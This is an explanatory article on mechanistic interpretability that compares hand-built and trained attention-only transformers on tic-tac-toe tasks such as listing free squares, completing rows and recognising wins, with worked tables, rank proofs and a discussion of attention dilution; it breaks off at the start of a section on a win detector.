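# Small games as tests of interpretability: hand-built and trained transformer solutions

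## What is compared, and why small games are used

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The comparison is slightly inexact, because nobody wrote source code for the network. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it. Engineers choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts a very large collection of numbers, the weights, until the outputs are good.

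When researchers try to interpret a large model, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Suppose a researcher finds a component that seems to retrieve facts about Paris, and shows that tampering with it changes the model's output about Paris. Barez and colleagues point out that the component might be the whole mechanism or just one of several that do the job jointly, and that it is hard to tell which. There is no original program to check the explanation against, so a wrong but plausible explanation can go uncorrected for a long time.

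Small tasks offer a way round this. For a task like listing the free squares of a tic-tac-toe board, a person can choose working weights by hand, without any training. This gives researchers one valid solution to compare against. They can then train the same architecture from a random start and see whether the trained solution works the same way.

### What a small game offers

The rules of tic-tac-toe fit in a sentence, so there is never a dispute about which moves are legal or who has won. The list of possible inputs is also short. In *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, Jesper Juul describes using a program to play through all 255,168 possible games, of which the first player wins 131,184, the second wins 77,904 and 46,080 are draws. Those games pass through only 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as the same position.

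A small network can run on every one of these games in very little time, so a researcher can find out whether a tic-tac-toe network ever picks an occupied square by checking every game. A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so researchers have to test a sample, and the failure that matters may lie outside it.

Small networks also take little computing time to retrain. In *Learning What's Missing*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) trained 260,000 small transformers on the set complement task, in which a model must spread its prediction evenly over the tokens that have not yet appeared. They chose it because a player of any board game, from tic-tac-toe to go, has to know which positions are still free. Training took 1,024 hours on H100 processors, or about 14 seconds of processor time per network. Few groups can afford to train a large language model twice. With networks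 this small, a researcher can measure how often training produces a given solution, whereas a single network, such as the tic-tac-toe transformer AlphaToe, shows only that training produced it once.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that findings from toy models may not carry over to large networks. Small games are useful for testing whether a method of explanation works at all, but they are poorly suited to finding out what is inside a commercial chatbot.

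### One small transformer, with numbers

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a score for each possible next token. In a game, a token is usually a square of the board, and the sequence is the record of moves so far. The blog post *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* gives an easier first example, using letters. It describes a transformer with every weight set by hand so that it continues the pattern aabaabaab and so on. If the last two letters are both a, the next is b, and otherwise it is a.

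Take the three-token input a, a, b. The right continuation is a.

The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model. Here the list has eight slots. The first five record the token's place in the sequence, the next two record which letter it is, and the last is scratch space:

- first token, a: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- second token, a: (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
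- third token, b: (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

Attention is the next step, and the only one in which information moves between tokens. The attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each embedding. The query describes which information is relevant to a token, and the key describes which information a token contains. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match. In this network, the third token's query matches the keys at the second and third positions, so the scores for the three tokens are 0, 1,024 and 1,024. (A routine rescaling shrinks them all by the same factor.) The softmax function then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Equal scores get equal weights and a score far below the others gets a weight of almost zero, so the weights here are 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

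The value is what a token contributes once another token attends to it. The author made it +1 for a and −1 for b. The weighted average at the third token is therefore

0 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

If the last two letters had both been a, the average would have been 1. The average already determines the answer, and the remaining weights only convert it into scores for the two letters. An average of 0 gives a score of 1,024 for a and 0 for b, and an average of 1 reverses the scores.

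The network adds this result to the embedding it started from. Every transformer layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read from. The third token's own embedding puts a 1 in the slot for b, so the final scores, called logits, are 1,024 for a and 1 for b. A last softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two options, a difference of 1 between the logits would give roughly 73% and 27%. The difference here is 1,023, so the network predicts a with a probability of effectively 100%. Over a run of thirty letters, it got all 27 of its test predictions right.

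This network has no MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which follows the attention step in an ordinary transformer layer. An MLP works on each position separately and applies a non-linear function, so its response to two inputs together can differ from the sum of its responses to each alone. For instance, a unit that computes max(0, x − 1), where x is the sum of its incoming signals, outputs 0 when one signal of size 1 arrives and 1 when two do. This non-linearity is useful but makes MLPs hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis, reported much less success with them, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

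### The shared formula

Without an MLP, and with only one layer and one attention head, a transformer becomes simple enough to write on one line. Elhage and colleagues got there by multiplying out the layers. Described layer by layer, the network is a product: embed the tokens, apply attention, convert to scores. Multiplied out, it is a sum in which each term follows a single route from input to output. There are only two routes. The last token can go straight to the output, bypassing attention, or tokens can go through the attention head:

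logits = B[last token] + α₁ D[token₁] + α₂ D[token₂] + … + αₛ D[tokenₛ]

Here, s is the sequence length and the α's are the attention weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The formula adds the direct path's contribution from the last token to the attention-weighted average of each token's contribution.

B and D are square tables with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Row t of B lists what the direct path adds to each possible next token's score when t is the last token. Row t of D lists what t adds to each score when the head attends to it fully. Zsámboki and colleagues write these tables as B = EU and D = E W_V W_O U, where E holds the embeddings, U converts the residual stream into scores, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. These formulas leave out a step that normalises the length of the embeddings before the head uses them.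 In constant attention, the head gives every token the same weight, so each attention weight α is 1/s.

For the aab network the two tables are tiny.

| | Added to the score for a | Added to the score for b |
|---|---|---|
| B[a] | 1 | 0 |
| B[b] | 0 | 1 |
| D[a] | 0 | 1,024 |
| D[b] | 2,048 | −1,024 |

For the input a, a, b, the head averages D[a] and D[b], which gives 1,024 and 0. Adding B[b] gives 1,024 and 1, as before. For an input that ends in two a's, the average is D[a], and the scores are 1 and 1,024 in favour of b. Two rows of numbers that one can read directly have replaced the trick with plus and minus signs.

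The formula separates how much each token counts, which the attention weights determine, from how the token affects the scores, which D determines. A head might attend heavily to a token whose row in D is flat, and that attention would have no effect on the prediction, even if it stood out in a diagram.

The tables B and D are also the right level at which to compare two networks. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Two networks can therefore behave identically and have the same B and D even though their raw matrices E and U look nothing alike. The tables can also differ without affecting the output. Because the attention weights add up to one, adding the same list of numbers to every row of D and subtracting it from every row of B leaves all the logits unchanged. The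 table above relies on this kind of freedom, since the handmade network adds a fixed 1,024 to the score for a regardless of input, and that constant can be included in D. Adding one constant to all the logits also leaves the probabilities unchanged. A mismatch between a trained table and a hand-built one is therefore meaningful only if it remains after allowing for these shifts.

The main advantage of a game is its small size. Elhage and colleagues studied language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a single table like D had about 2.5 billion entries. They concluded that a one-layer attention-only model held no more "algorithmic mystery", but that it contained far too much for a person to keep in mind. For a tic-tac-toe board with one token per square, D has 81 entries, few enough for a person to look at them all.

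### Setting weights by hand

The 2021 framework came with exercises in which the reader writes down the individual weights of attention heads that carry out a given algorithm. Their stated purpose was to make sure that an understanding of the mechanism extended to single parameters and did not gloss over any confusion.

One exercise is to find weights that make two heads in successive layers, each attending to the previous token, copy information from two tokens back. The solution uses seven eighths of the two heads' capacity for ordinary copying and one eighth for copying from two tokens back, which shows that a head can have more than one job. Two other exercises build an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, in two different ways. In the first version, one head looks up the position of the earlier occurrence and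 a later head moves one place on from there. In the second, one head records at each token which token came before it, and a later head searches those records. Some ways of encoding position don't make it available to the value step, which rules out the first version. Where both versions are possible, they produce the same behaviour, so a network's outputs don't show which one it contains.

The handmade aab network is a more relaxed exercise of the same kind. Its author spent an evening assigning weights to understand what queries, keys and values were for. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) starts from hand-set weights that implement a known algorithm, then constrains further training so that the result stays related to them. Comparing a trained network with a hand-built solution is informative when training comes first and interpretation afterwards, which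 is the usual order.

### Three questions

Comparing a hand-built solution with a trained one raises three separate questions: whether the architecture can represent a solution, whether training finds one, and whether the trained model uses the solution the researcher has in mind. People easily confuse these questions, but each requires different evidence.

Finding a set of working weights proves that a transformer can represent a solution to the game. Failing to find any proves very little, since the person searching may have missed them. Proving that none exist requires a mathematical argument that covers every possible choice of weights.

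Whether training finds a solution has to be tested by experiment. AdderBoard, a public challenge that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, shows that a solution can exist at a size where training has not yet found one. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, and hand-coded and trained entries are ranked separately. By April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Papailiopoulos explains the gap by saying that hand-coded models do not have to be discoverable by training. That is surely part of the explanation, but a leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, and both numbers are only the best results so far. The challenge began with two AI coding agents, which produced trained models of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, and several entrants reported a sharp drop in accuracy below about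 800 parameters. Later entries went far below that with different data formats, training schedules and shared weights, so a failure to find a solution by training is evidence only about the training methods tried.

When researchers ask whether "SGD" would find a solution, they usually mean stochastic gradient descent or one of its common variants, Adam and AdamW. Strictly, SGD measures on a small batch of examples how the error would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Most people now use Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent history, or AdamW, which also pulls weights towards zero. AdderBoard's rules allow weights found by Adam, or even by evolutionary search, yet describe a hand-coded entry as valid whether or not "SGD would find it". The difference can matter, because a pull towards small weights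 may favour some solutions over others. Zsámboki and colleagues, who used AdamW throughout, focus on constant attention in their theory because of earlier work in which this pull simplified the attention scores.

Perfect performance does not show that a trained network uses the hand-built solution. A network could pass on all 255,168 games of tic-tac-toe by applying the rule a person would write down, by applying a different rule that agrees with it on every input, or by using something close to a memorised table. To tell these apart in a one-layer attention-only model, a researcher has to extract B, D and the attention weights and compare them with the hand-built ones. If they agree, up to the harmless shifts, the explanation accounts for the whole computation and rules out the hidden second mechanism that Barez and colleagues worry about in larger models. If they disagree but the outputs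 are still right, the network has learned a solution that the researcher had not thought of.

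## Finding the free squares: a solution built by hand

If the squares of a tic-tac-toe board are numbered from 1 to 9, the sequence 5, 1, 9 describes a game in which the players have taken those three squares, in that order, and six are still free. In the set complement task, a model that reads this sequence must give each free square a probability of 1/6 and each taken square a probability of 0. More generally, the model reads s distinct tokens out of v, where 1 ≤ s < v, and must give a probability of 1/(v − s) to each token that has not appeared. The order of the moves and who took which square make no difference.

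Until somebody wins, the only requirement for a legal move in tic-tac-toe is that the square is free. In Othello, a move must also flip an opposing piece, and in go, a capture makes occupied points free again.

Zsámboki and colleagues ask for a uniform distribution over the valid moves because they don't want such a basic component to favour any of them. This is much stricter than asking only for legal moves. After the moves 5, 1, 9, a model that put all its probability on square 2 would make a legal move but still do badly at the task. Its illegal token probability (the total probability on taken squares) would be 0, but its total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the correct ones) would be 5/6.

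A softmax never outputs exactly 0, so no transformer of this kind can be perfect. The paper therefore defines a model as having precision C if all free tokens have the same logit and that logit is more than C above the logit of every taken token. As C grows, the output approaches the ideal distribution.

### Nine squares in eight dimensions

The hand-built model has one layer, one attention head and no MLP, so its logits are, as in the previous section, B[last token] plus a weighted average of the D rows of all tokens so far. Its query and key weights are all zero, so every attention score is 0 and each token so far gets equal weight. The model has no information about position and doesn't need any.

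Its embeddings have v − 1 slots, one fewer than there are tokens. Each token except the last in the vocabulary has a slot of its own, with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The remaining token, square 9 on our board, has −1 in all eight slots. To score squares 1 to 8, the output weights read the matching slot and flip its sign. Square 9 always scores 0. The attention head multiplies everything by vC before passing it on, which for C = 1 gives these tables:

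| | Added to the token's own score | Added to every other score |
|---|---|---|
| D, squares 1 to 8 | −9 | 0 |
| D, square 9 | 0 | +9 |
| B, squares 1 to 8 | −1 | 0 |
| B, square 9 | 0 | +1 |

Each taken square except square 9 lowers its own score. When square 9 is taken, the other eight scores rise by 9 instead, which has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering square 9's score by 9.

For the sequence 5, 1, 9, the head averages three rows of D. Squares 1 and 5 get (−9 + 9)/3 = 0, square 9 gets 0, and each free square gets 9/3 = 3. The direct path then adds 1 to every square except square 9, the latest move. The final logits are 4 for the free squares, 1 for squares 1 and 5, and 0 for square 9. After the softmax, each free square has a probability of 16.3%, compared with the ideal 16.7%, and the three taken squares share the remaining 1.9%. Setting C to 2 instead of 1 cuts their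 combined share to 0.1%.

For any sequence, a free square scores vC/s + 1 higher than the latest move and vC/s higher than every earlier move. Since s is less than v, both gaps are larger than C. So a one-layer transformer can represent an arbitrarily accurate solution for a board of any size.

### Why seven dimensions are too few

This can't be done with fewer slots. The proof uses the rank of a table, which is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them can be made by scaling and adding the others. If a table of scores comes from embeddings with d slots, its rank is at most d.

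After a single move t, the logits are row t of B + D. Precision requires every entry in that row to be equal except the entry for t, which must be lower. B + D is therefore constant along each row, except for a lower value on the diagonal.

Zsámboki and colleagues prove a lemma about a slightly larger family of tables. Suppose each entry is a number for its row plus a number for its column, and each diagonal entry is lower than that by some positive amount, w_t for row t. Then the rank is at least v − 1. To see why, multiply the table by a list x of v numbers that add up to zero:

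- The row numbers contribute nothing, because each multiplies a sum of zero.
- The column numbers contribute the same amount to every entry of the result. Call it α.
- The diagonal contributes −w_t x_t to entry t.

The result is zero everywhere only if x_t = α/w_t for every t. All the x's would then have the same sign as α, so they could add up to zero only if they were all zero. The table therefore never turns a non-zero list of this kind into zero. Such lists form a space of v − 1 dimensions, so the rank and d are both at least v − 1.

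The hand-built model has exactly v − 1 embedding dimensions, so the bound is tight. The theorem assumes constant attention, but the bound holds for a one-layer, attention-only transformer with any attention pattern, because a token alone in the sequence always gets an attention weight of 1.

The second bound, on the number of dimensions inside the attention head, does use constant attention. In a sequence of two moves, with t as the latest move and u as the one before, the logits are B[t] + (D[t] + D[u])/2. These must be equal across all free squares, and the one-move case requires the same of B[t] + D[t]. Subtracting shows that D[u] and D[t] differ by a constant on every square other than t and u. On a board with at least four squares, this forces D into the form the lemma covers. The margin at length 2 also forces each diagonal entry of D to be more than 2C below its row and column numbers.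 The rank of D is therefore also at least v − 1, and the head needs at least that many value dimensions.

Both proofs rely on exact equality between the free squares, which a trained network will never quite reach. Their conclusion still holds when the equality is close enough, because a small enough error cannot lower the rank of a table. A network with seven dimensions can be roughly right on a nine-square board, but its error cannot be made arbitrarily small.

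*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar threshold for a harder problem, counting how often a token occurs. A head with constant attention builds a histogram of the sequence, and this works perfectly if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary. With half that many dimensions or fewer, the tokens interfere with one another, and on some sequences of length n the error is at least of order √n. The paper also gives a construction that needs far fewer dimensions, in which the head attends only to copies of the token being counted and an MLP whose width grows with n converts the result into a count. The attention-only model has no MLP to do this conversion.

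### A more symmetrical version

The 2025 paper mistakenly describes the hand-built model's embedding vectors as having equal length. Eight of the nine vectors have length 1, but the vector for square 9, with −1 in every slot, has length √8, or about 2.83. In general its length is √(v − 1). A revised version from February 2026, *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, keeps the same matrices but omits the remark.

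The difference matters if the model normalises its embeddings before the head uses them. Normalising gives all nine vectors the same length, so the head pushes any other taken square down 2.83 times as much as it does square 9. The free squares still rank highest, but by an uneven margin.

One can repair this without adding a dimension. Three vectors of length 1 can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which fits in a plane, and four can point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which fits in ordinary space. In the same way, v vectors can point to the corners of a regular simplex in v − 1 dimensions, all of length 1 and all equally far apart. The vectors add up to zero. It follows that the inner product of any two of them is −1/(v − 1), which for nine squares is −1/8. (The inner product of a vector of length 1 with itself is 1.)

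Let each entry of D be −K times the inner product of the two tokens' vectors, where K > 0 sets the strength of the effect. Each taken square then lowers its own score by K and raises each of the others by K/8. This calculation leaves out the direct path for now. If the output weights are the embeddings with their signs flipped, the direct path lowers the latest move's score a little further, so omitting it slightly understates the model's performance.

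After s moves, every free square has a logit of K/8. A taken square gets −K/s from itself and K/(8s) from each of the other s − 1 moves, which comes to −K(9 − s)/(8s). The gap between free and taken squares is

K/8 + K(9 − s)/(8s) = 9K/(8s).

### How the gap shrinks

The s in the denominator comes from attention dilution. Attention weights add up to one, so each new token takes weight away from the tokens before it. The row of D for square 5 stays the same throughout the game, but by the end it counts for only an eighth as much as at the start.

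The table shows the effect for two strengths. With K = 47, the probability of an illegal token stays near 1% even when only one square is free.

| Moves so far | Gap, K = 47 | Illegal probability | Gap, K = 5 | Illegal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | below 0.0001% | 5.6 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 26.4 | below 0.0001% | 2.8 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 13.2 | 0.0001% | 1.4 | 16% |
| 6 | 8.8 | 0.03% | 0.9 | 44% |
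| 8 | 6.6 | 1.1% | 0.7 | 80% |

The model with K = 5 looks excellent after one move and very poor after eight, but its highest-scoring square is always free. After eight moves, it gives the free square a probability of 20% and each taken square 10%. A researcher who checked only the model's top choice would conclude that it had solved the task at every length.

A larger K fixes the problem for any given board, but the K required grows with the size of the board. When one point is left on a 361-point go board, K would have to be about 3,760 to keep the illegal probability at 1%. Weight decay, the part of AdamW that pulls weights towards small values, discourages such a large K during training.

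A better attention pattern wouldn't help much either. The model has to push down every taken square, and if s tokens share a total weight of one, at least one of them gets 1/s or less. The direct path could handle the latest move by itself, leaving s − 1 tokens to share the weight. Apart from that, attention can do no better here than equal shares.

### From two moves to eight

If the gap shrinks this regularly, a model that is right on short sequences ought to be right on long ones too, though by a smaller margin. Zsámboki and colleagues state this as a theorem. If a model has constant attention and precision C at lengths 1 and 2, and if the gap between a free square and the taken one after a single move is less than 2C, then the model has precision 2C/s at every length s greater than 2.

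The rank argument shows why no model can satisfy these assumptions as printed. For boards of four or more squares, precision at lengths 1 and 2 forces D and B into a simple form, and the harmless shifts described in the previous section simplify it further. Only two numbers per token still affect the gaps. The first, k, is how much a token lowers its own score through attention when it has full weight, and the second, b, is how much it lowers its own score through the direct path. Both are measured relative to the scores of the other tokens. At length s, a free square scores higher than an earlier move by k/s and higher than the latest move by k/s + b.

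At length 2, both gaps must be larger than C, so

k/2 > C and k/2 + b > C.

Adding these gives k + b > 2C. But the extra condition requires k + b, the gap after one move, to be less than 2C. The paper's hand-built model also breaks the condition, with a gap of 9C + 1 after one move on a nine-square board. The condition is unchanged in the February 2026 version.

The condition is needed because the proof goes up one length at a time, adding the inequality for length 2 to the inequality for length s. This counts the latest token's one-move gap one time too many, so the gap must be small enough that subtracting it leaves enough margin.

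Some extra condition is necessary. For example, if k = 10 and b = −3.5, the direct path raises the score of the square just taken. After one move the gap is 6.5. After two moves it is 5 for the earlier square and 1.5 for the latest one, so the model has precision 1 at both lengths. After three moves the gap for the latest square is 10/3 − 3.5, or about −0.17, and the model gives its highest score to that square, even though it has just been taken.

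A sufficient condition is that b is never negative, meaning that the direct path does not raise the latest token's own score relative to the others. Every gap is then at least k/s. Since k is more than 2C, every gap is more than 2C/s, which is the bound in the theorem. The hand-built model has b = 1, so it satisfies this condition. A slightly negative b would also work, as long as its absolute value stayed below (k − 2C)/(v − 1).

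With this repair, the theorem is a strong result about length generalization. If a constant-attention model has a well-behaved direct path and answers correctly on one and two moves, its scores stay in the correct order for the whole game, although its confidence falls as the game goes on.

### Restoring the gap

Dilution shrinks the attention head's output, and the February 2026 paper is named after a remedy, a normalisation step that rescales this output to a fixed length. In the simplex model, the sum of s of the nine vectors has length √(s(9 − s)/8), which is the same for s = 8 as for s = 1 because eight of the vectors add up to minus the ninth. With the step, the gap would therefore be as large after eight moves as after one, though it would dip to 63% of that size after four or five moves. Without the step, it falls steadily to 12.5%. Zsámboki and colleagues report that the step also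 helped their trained models on sequences longer than those in training.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) had already used normalisation for this purpose in hand-built transformers. One example decides whether a string of bits begins with a 1. Its attention head gives the first bit a weight of eᶜ/(eᶜ + n − 1), where n is the number of positions and c is a constant. With c = 5, the weight is 94% for ten positions and 13% for a thousand. In tests, it classified strings of up to 1,000 bits without error, but its output probability moved closer to one half as the strings grew, much like the K = 5 model above.

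They also tried a simpler fix, multiplying the attention scores by log n. The weight on the first bit becomes nᶜ/(nᶜ + n − 1), which stays above one half for any c of at least 1, however long the string. The change helped trained transformers generalise to longer strings and improved machine translation. It would have no effect on the set complement task, because the scores in a constant-attention head are equal and remain equal after multiplication by log n.

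A model can counteract dilution by concentrating its attention when the answer depends on one token, but this doesn't help when the answer depends on all of them, and the model has to enlarge the result afterwards. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call a function "sharp" if it depends on a fixed number of inputs, as the maximum of a list does. Neither an average nor a list of free squares is sharp in this sense.

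Veličković and colleagues proved that without a length-dependent fix, attention must eventually fail to concentrate as the input grows. If the largest and smallest attention scores differ by at most δ, no token among n can have a weight above e^δ/n. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, δ has an upper limit that does not depend on n, so every weight shrinks towards zero as n increases. They measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over its heads was 5.7, which limits any single token to about 7% of the attention. The largest value was 14.8, which is enough for a head to concentrate almost entirely on one token at that length.

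*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the rate of decline for attention scores that depend only on distance. The target's weight at length L is 1/(1 + (L − 1)r), where r measures how strongly the other tokens compete on average. Constant attention is the case r = 1, which gives 1/L. A head that picks out its target well has a small r, which delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

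The same thing happens in language models that search long inputs. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a query. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual heads still gave that document the top score more often than the model named it, but they also got worse as the collection grew. On one benchmark at full size, scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and letting some layers attend to fewer documents together raised accuracy from 0.2% to 20.0%, compared with 20.2% for a conventional search model of the same size.

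Longer inputs cause other problems besides dilution. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) compared models with 345 million parameters, trained on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Logarithmic scaling roughly halved the dilution of attention in an ordinary transformer and restored part of its ability to retrieve information from longer inputs. Another design, which attends to a fixed number of blocks of text, had hardly any dilution even without this scaling. But its accuracy on the simplest retrieval task fell from 89% to 25% when the input became four times as long, because it increasingly failed to rank the right block first.

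## Completing a row and recognising a win: what attention can do alone

One attention head without an MLP can complete rows, but it cannot recognise wins, which means deciding whether a line is already complete. In row completion, the model is given all but one of the squares of a line and must predict the missing one, so the given squares must raise the score of a square that is not in the input. To list the free squares, the head only has to add up separate effects, because each taken square lowers its own score.

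Zsámboki and colleagues cover only free squares, and nobody seems to have published a hand-built transformer for row completion. The tables, proofs and win detector below are therefore worked examples that readers can check by hand. The tables assume constant attention and no direct path, so each square's score is the average of what the seen squares contribute to it through D. A designer can remove the direct path by making the output weights read only slots that the head writes to.

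### Three separate rows

Suppose that only the three horizontal rows of the board count as lines, and that each seen square adds 1 to the scores of the other two squares in its row and subtracts 2 from its own. After squares 1 and 2, the average score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for square 3, (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 for squares 1 and 2, and 0 for the other six squares. The square that completes the row therefore has the highest score.

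Longer rows work the same way. In a row of n squares, each seen square subtracts n − 1 from its own score. Once n − 1 of them have appeared, the missing square scores 1, the seen ones score −1/(n − 1) and every square in another row scores 0. In the set complement task the gap shrank as the sequence grew, but here the missing square stays at least one point ahead however long the row is, because all the tokens raise it and averaging their contributions doesn't lower its score.

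The table also needs fewer dimensions than a list of the free squares, which takes at least eight for the same board. The three rows of D that belong to one line of the board add up to zero, so only two of them are independent, and the whole table has rank 6.

### All eight lines

Real tic-tac-toe also has three columns and two diagonals. Two lines never share more than one square, so the eight lines contain 8 × 3 = 24 different pairs of squares, out of the 36 pairs on the board, and for each of the 24 exactly one square completes the line.

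The obvious rule, adding 1 to every square that shares a line with a seen square, produces a tie for 22 of the 24 pairs. For example, squares 1 and 2 both share a row with 3, but square 1 also shares a diagonal with 5, and square 2 shares the middle column with it, so 3 and 5 tie. The rule gives a clear answer only for two opposite edges, such as 2 and 8.

A less uniform table can break the ties. The board looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection, so a table needs only one entry for each relation between two squares. In the table below, "edge" means square 2, 4, 6 or 8, and "touching" squares share a side. Each of the two right-hand columns gives a different solution.

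| Seen square | Square it affects | Decimal solution | Whole-number solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | adjacent corner | 0 | 2 |
| Corner | opposite corner | 2 | 5 |
| Corner | touching edge | 1.5 | 4 |
| Corner | far edge | 0 | 0 |
| Corner | centre | 1 | 3 |
| Edge | touching corner | 1.5 | 2 |
| Edge | far corner | −3 | −3 |
| Edge | neighbouring edge | −3 | −1 |
| Edge | opposite edge | 1.3 | 3 |
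| Edge | centre | 0 | 0 |
| Centre | any corner | −0.4 | 0 |
| Centre | any edge | 0 | 0 |
| Any | itself | −10 | −10 |

For squares 1 and 2 again, the decimal solution gives square 3 0 from the corner and 1.5 from the edge, an average of 0.75. Square 5 gets 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. The second-highest average now belongs to square 8, which gets 0 and 1.3, or 0.65, so square 3 leads by 0.1.

The 24 pairs fall into six kinds, and by symmetry it is enough to check one example of each.

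| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Example | Margin, decimal | Margin, whole-number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent corners | 4 | 1, 3 → 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposite corners | 2 | 1, 9 → 5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Corner and touching edge | 8 | 1, 2 → 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Corner and centre | 4 | 1, 5 → 9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Opposite edges | 2 | 2, 8 → 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Edge and centre | 4 | 2, 5 → 8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

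Both solutions are always right, but the decimal one only by a small margin. After squares 1 and 5, it gives square 9 a probability of 22% and squares 2 and 4 21% each. Multiplying every entry by 100 raises the probability of square 9 to 98.7% and makes the minimum gap 5 logits. The whole-number solution reaches the same gap with a factor of 10, and its largest entries are then a tenth as big. Weight decay would presumably favour the whole-number solution for this reason, though many other solutions exist.

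No table can make the margins very large compared with its entries. Let m be the smallest margin that a table achieves, measured on sums of two contributions, and write down four of the conditions it has to meet:

- After 1 and 2, square 3 must beat square 8.
- After 2 and 5, square 8 must beat square 1.
- After 1 and 5, square 9 must beat square 2.
- After 1 and 3, square 2 must beat square 9.

When the first three are added together, everything that the edge and the centre contribute cancels. What remains is a condition on the corner alone: its effects on an adjacent and an opposite corner must together exceed its effects on a touching and a far edge by at least 3m. The last condition requires twice the effect on a touching edge to exceed those same two corner effects by m. It follows that a corner has to favour a touching edge over a far edge by at least 4m. The whole-number solution has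 m = 1 and a difference of exactly 4, so it can't be improved in this respect. (The argument assumes a symmetrical table, but averaging any working table over the board's rotations and reflections gives a symmetrical one whose smallest margin is no worse.)

A trained model could therefore complete all 24 pairs correctly with a table that does not resemble the rules of the game. In the whole-number solution, the centre affects only its own score, although it lies on four of the eight lines. A researcher who expected to find "add 1 to every square on a shared line" would find some entries of the wrong size and others with the wrong sign.

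### Why one head cannot recognise a win

Twelve pairs of squares lie on no line, but a completion table still gives a square for each. After squares 2 and 4, the decimal solution ranks square 1 first by a margin of 1.5, twice its largest margin for a real line, so a large margin doesn't show that there is a line to complete.

Recognising one line is easy with an additive score, which sums a separate contribution from each square. If squares 1, 2 and 3 contribute 1 each and the others contribute 0, a player reaches 3 only by holding the whole top row. Recognising a win on any line is harder, because tic-tac-toe has eight lines and one threshold has to work for all of them.

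Suppose that the opponent holds squares 4 and 5, and that a model must score above some threshold θ when the player who has just moved has completed a line, and no higher than θ otherwise. Consider four sets of squares that this player might hold:

- {1, 2, 3} and {7, 8, 9}, which are wins
- {1, 2, 9} and {3, 7, 8}, which are not

The two wins together use squares 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 once each, and so do the two non-wins. With constant attention, each square contributes the same amount wherever it appears, so the two wins must have the same total score as the two non-wins. But the wins must total more than 2θ and the non-wins at most 2θ, which is impossible if the totals are equal. The direct path doesn't help, because its contributions to the wins and the non-wins are also equal if the player's last move is 1 in one win and one non-win, and 7 in the others.

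A cleverer attention pattern can't rescue a single head either. Take four games that all end with a move to the centre:

| Moves | Squares of the last player | Win? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 9, 4, 5 | 1, 5, 9 | yes |
| 3, 2, 7, 4, 5 | 3, 5, 7 | yes |
| 1, 2, 7, 4, 5 | 1, 5, 7 | no |
| 3, 2, 9, 4, 5 | 3, 5, 9 | no |

The last token is always 5, so the query is always the same, and the attention weight on a token before normalisation depends only on that token and its position. The softmax divides these weights by their total, which differs from game to game but is always positive. Multiplying the difference between the score and θ by this total therefore keeps its sign and leaves a sum of separate terms, one for each token. Each possible opening move and each possible third move appears in one win and one non-win, so the sums for the two wins must again add up to the same amount as those for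 the two non-wins. This gives the same contradiction as before, now for every choice of weights in a one-layer model with one head and no MLP.

The head fails because whether the third move completes a line depends on the player's first move. Square 9 completes a line if the player opened with 1 but not 3, and square 7 completes one if the player opened with 3 but not 1. The head can make the effect of an earlier move depend on the latest move, but not on another earlier move.

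The proof does not extend to two heads, because each head divides by its own total. Two heads can compute exclusive or, for example, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two bits is 1. The input is the two bits and a neutral final token, and one head gives every 1 an attention score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. A single 1 gets 58% of the attention, and two 1s get 84% between them, so the second 1 adds much less than the first. The other head does the same for 0s. The two heads' shares add up to 115% if the bits differ and 84% if they are the same, so a threshold in between gives the right answer. This example does not establish how many heads all eight lines of tic-tac-toe would need.

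### A win detector with eight units

An MLP solves the problem more directly, because it can apply a separate threshold to each line. The attention head only has to collect the squares of the player who has just moved.

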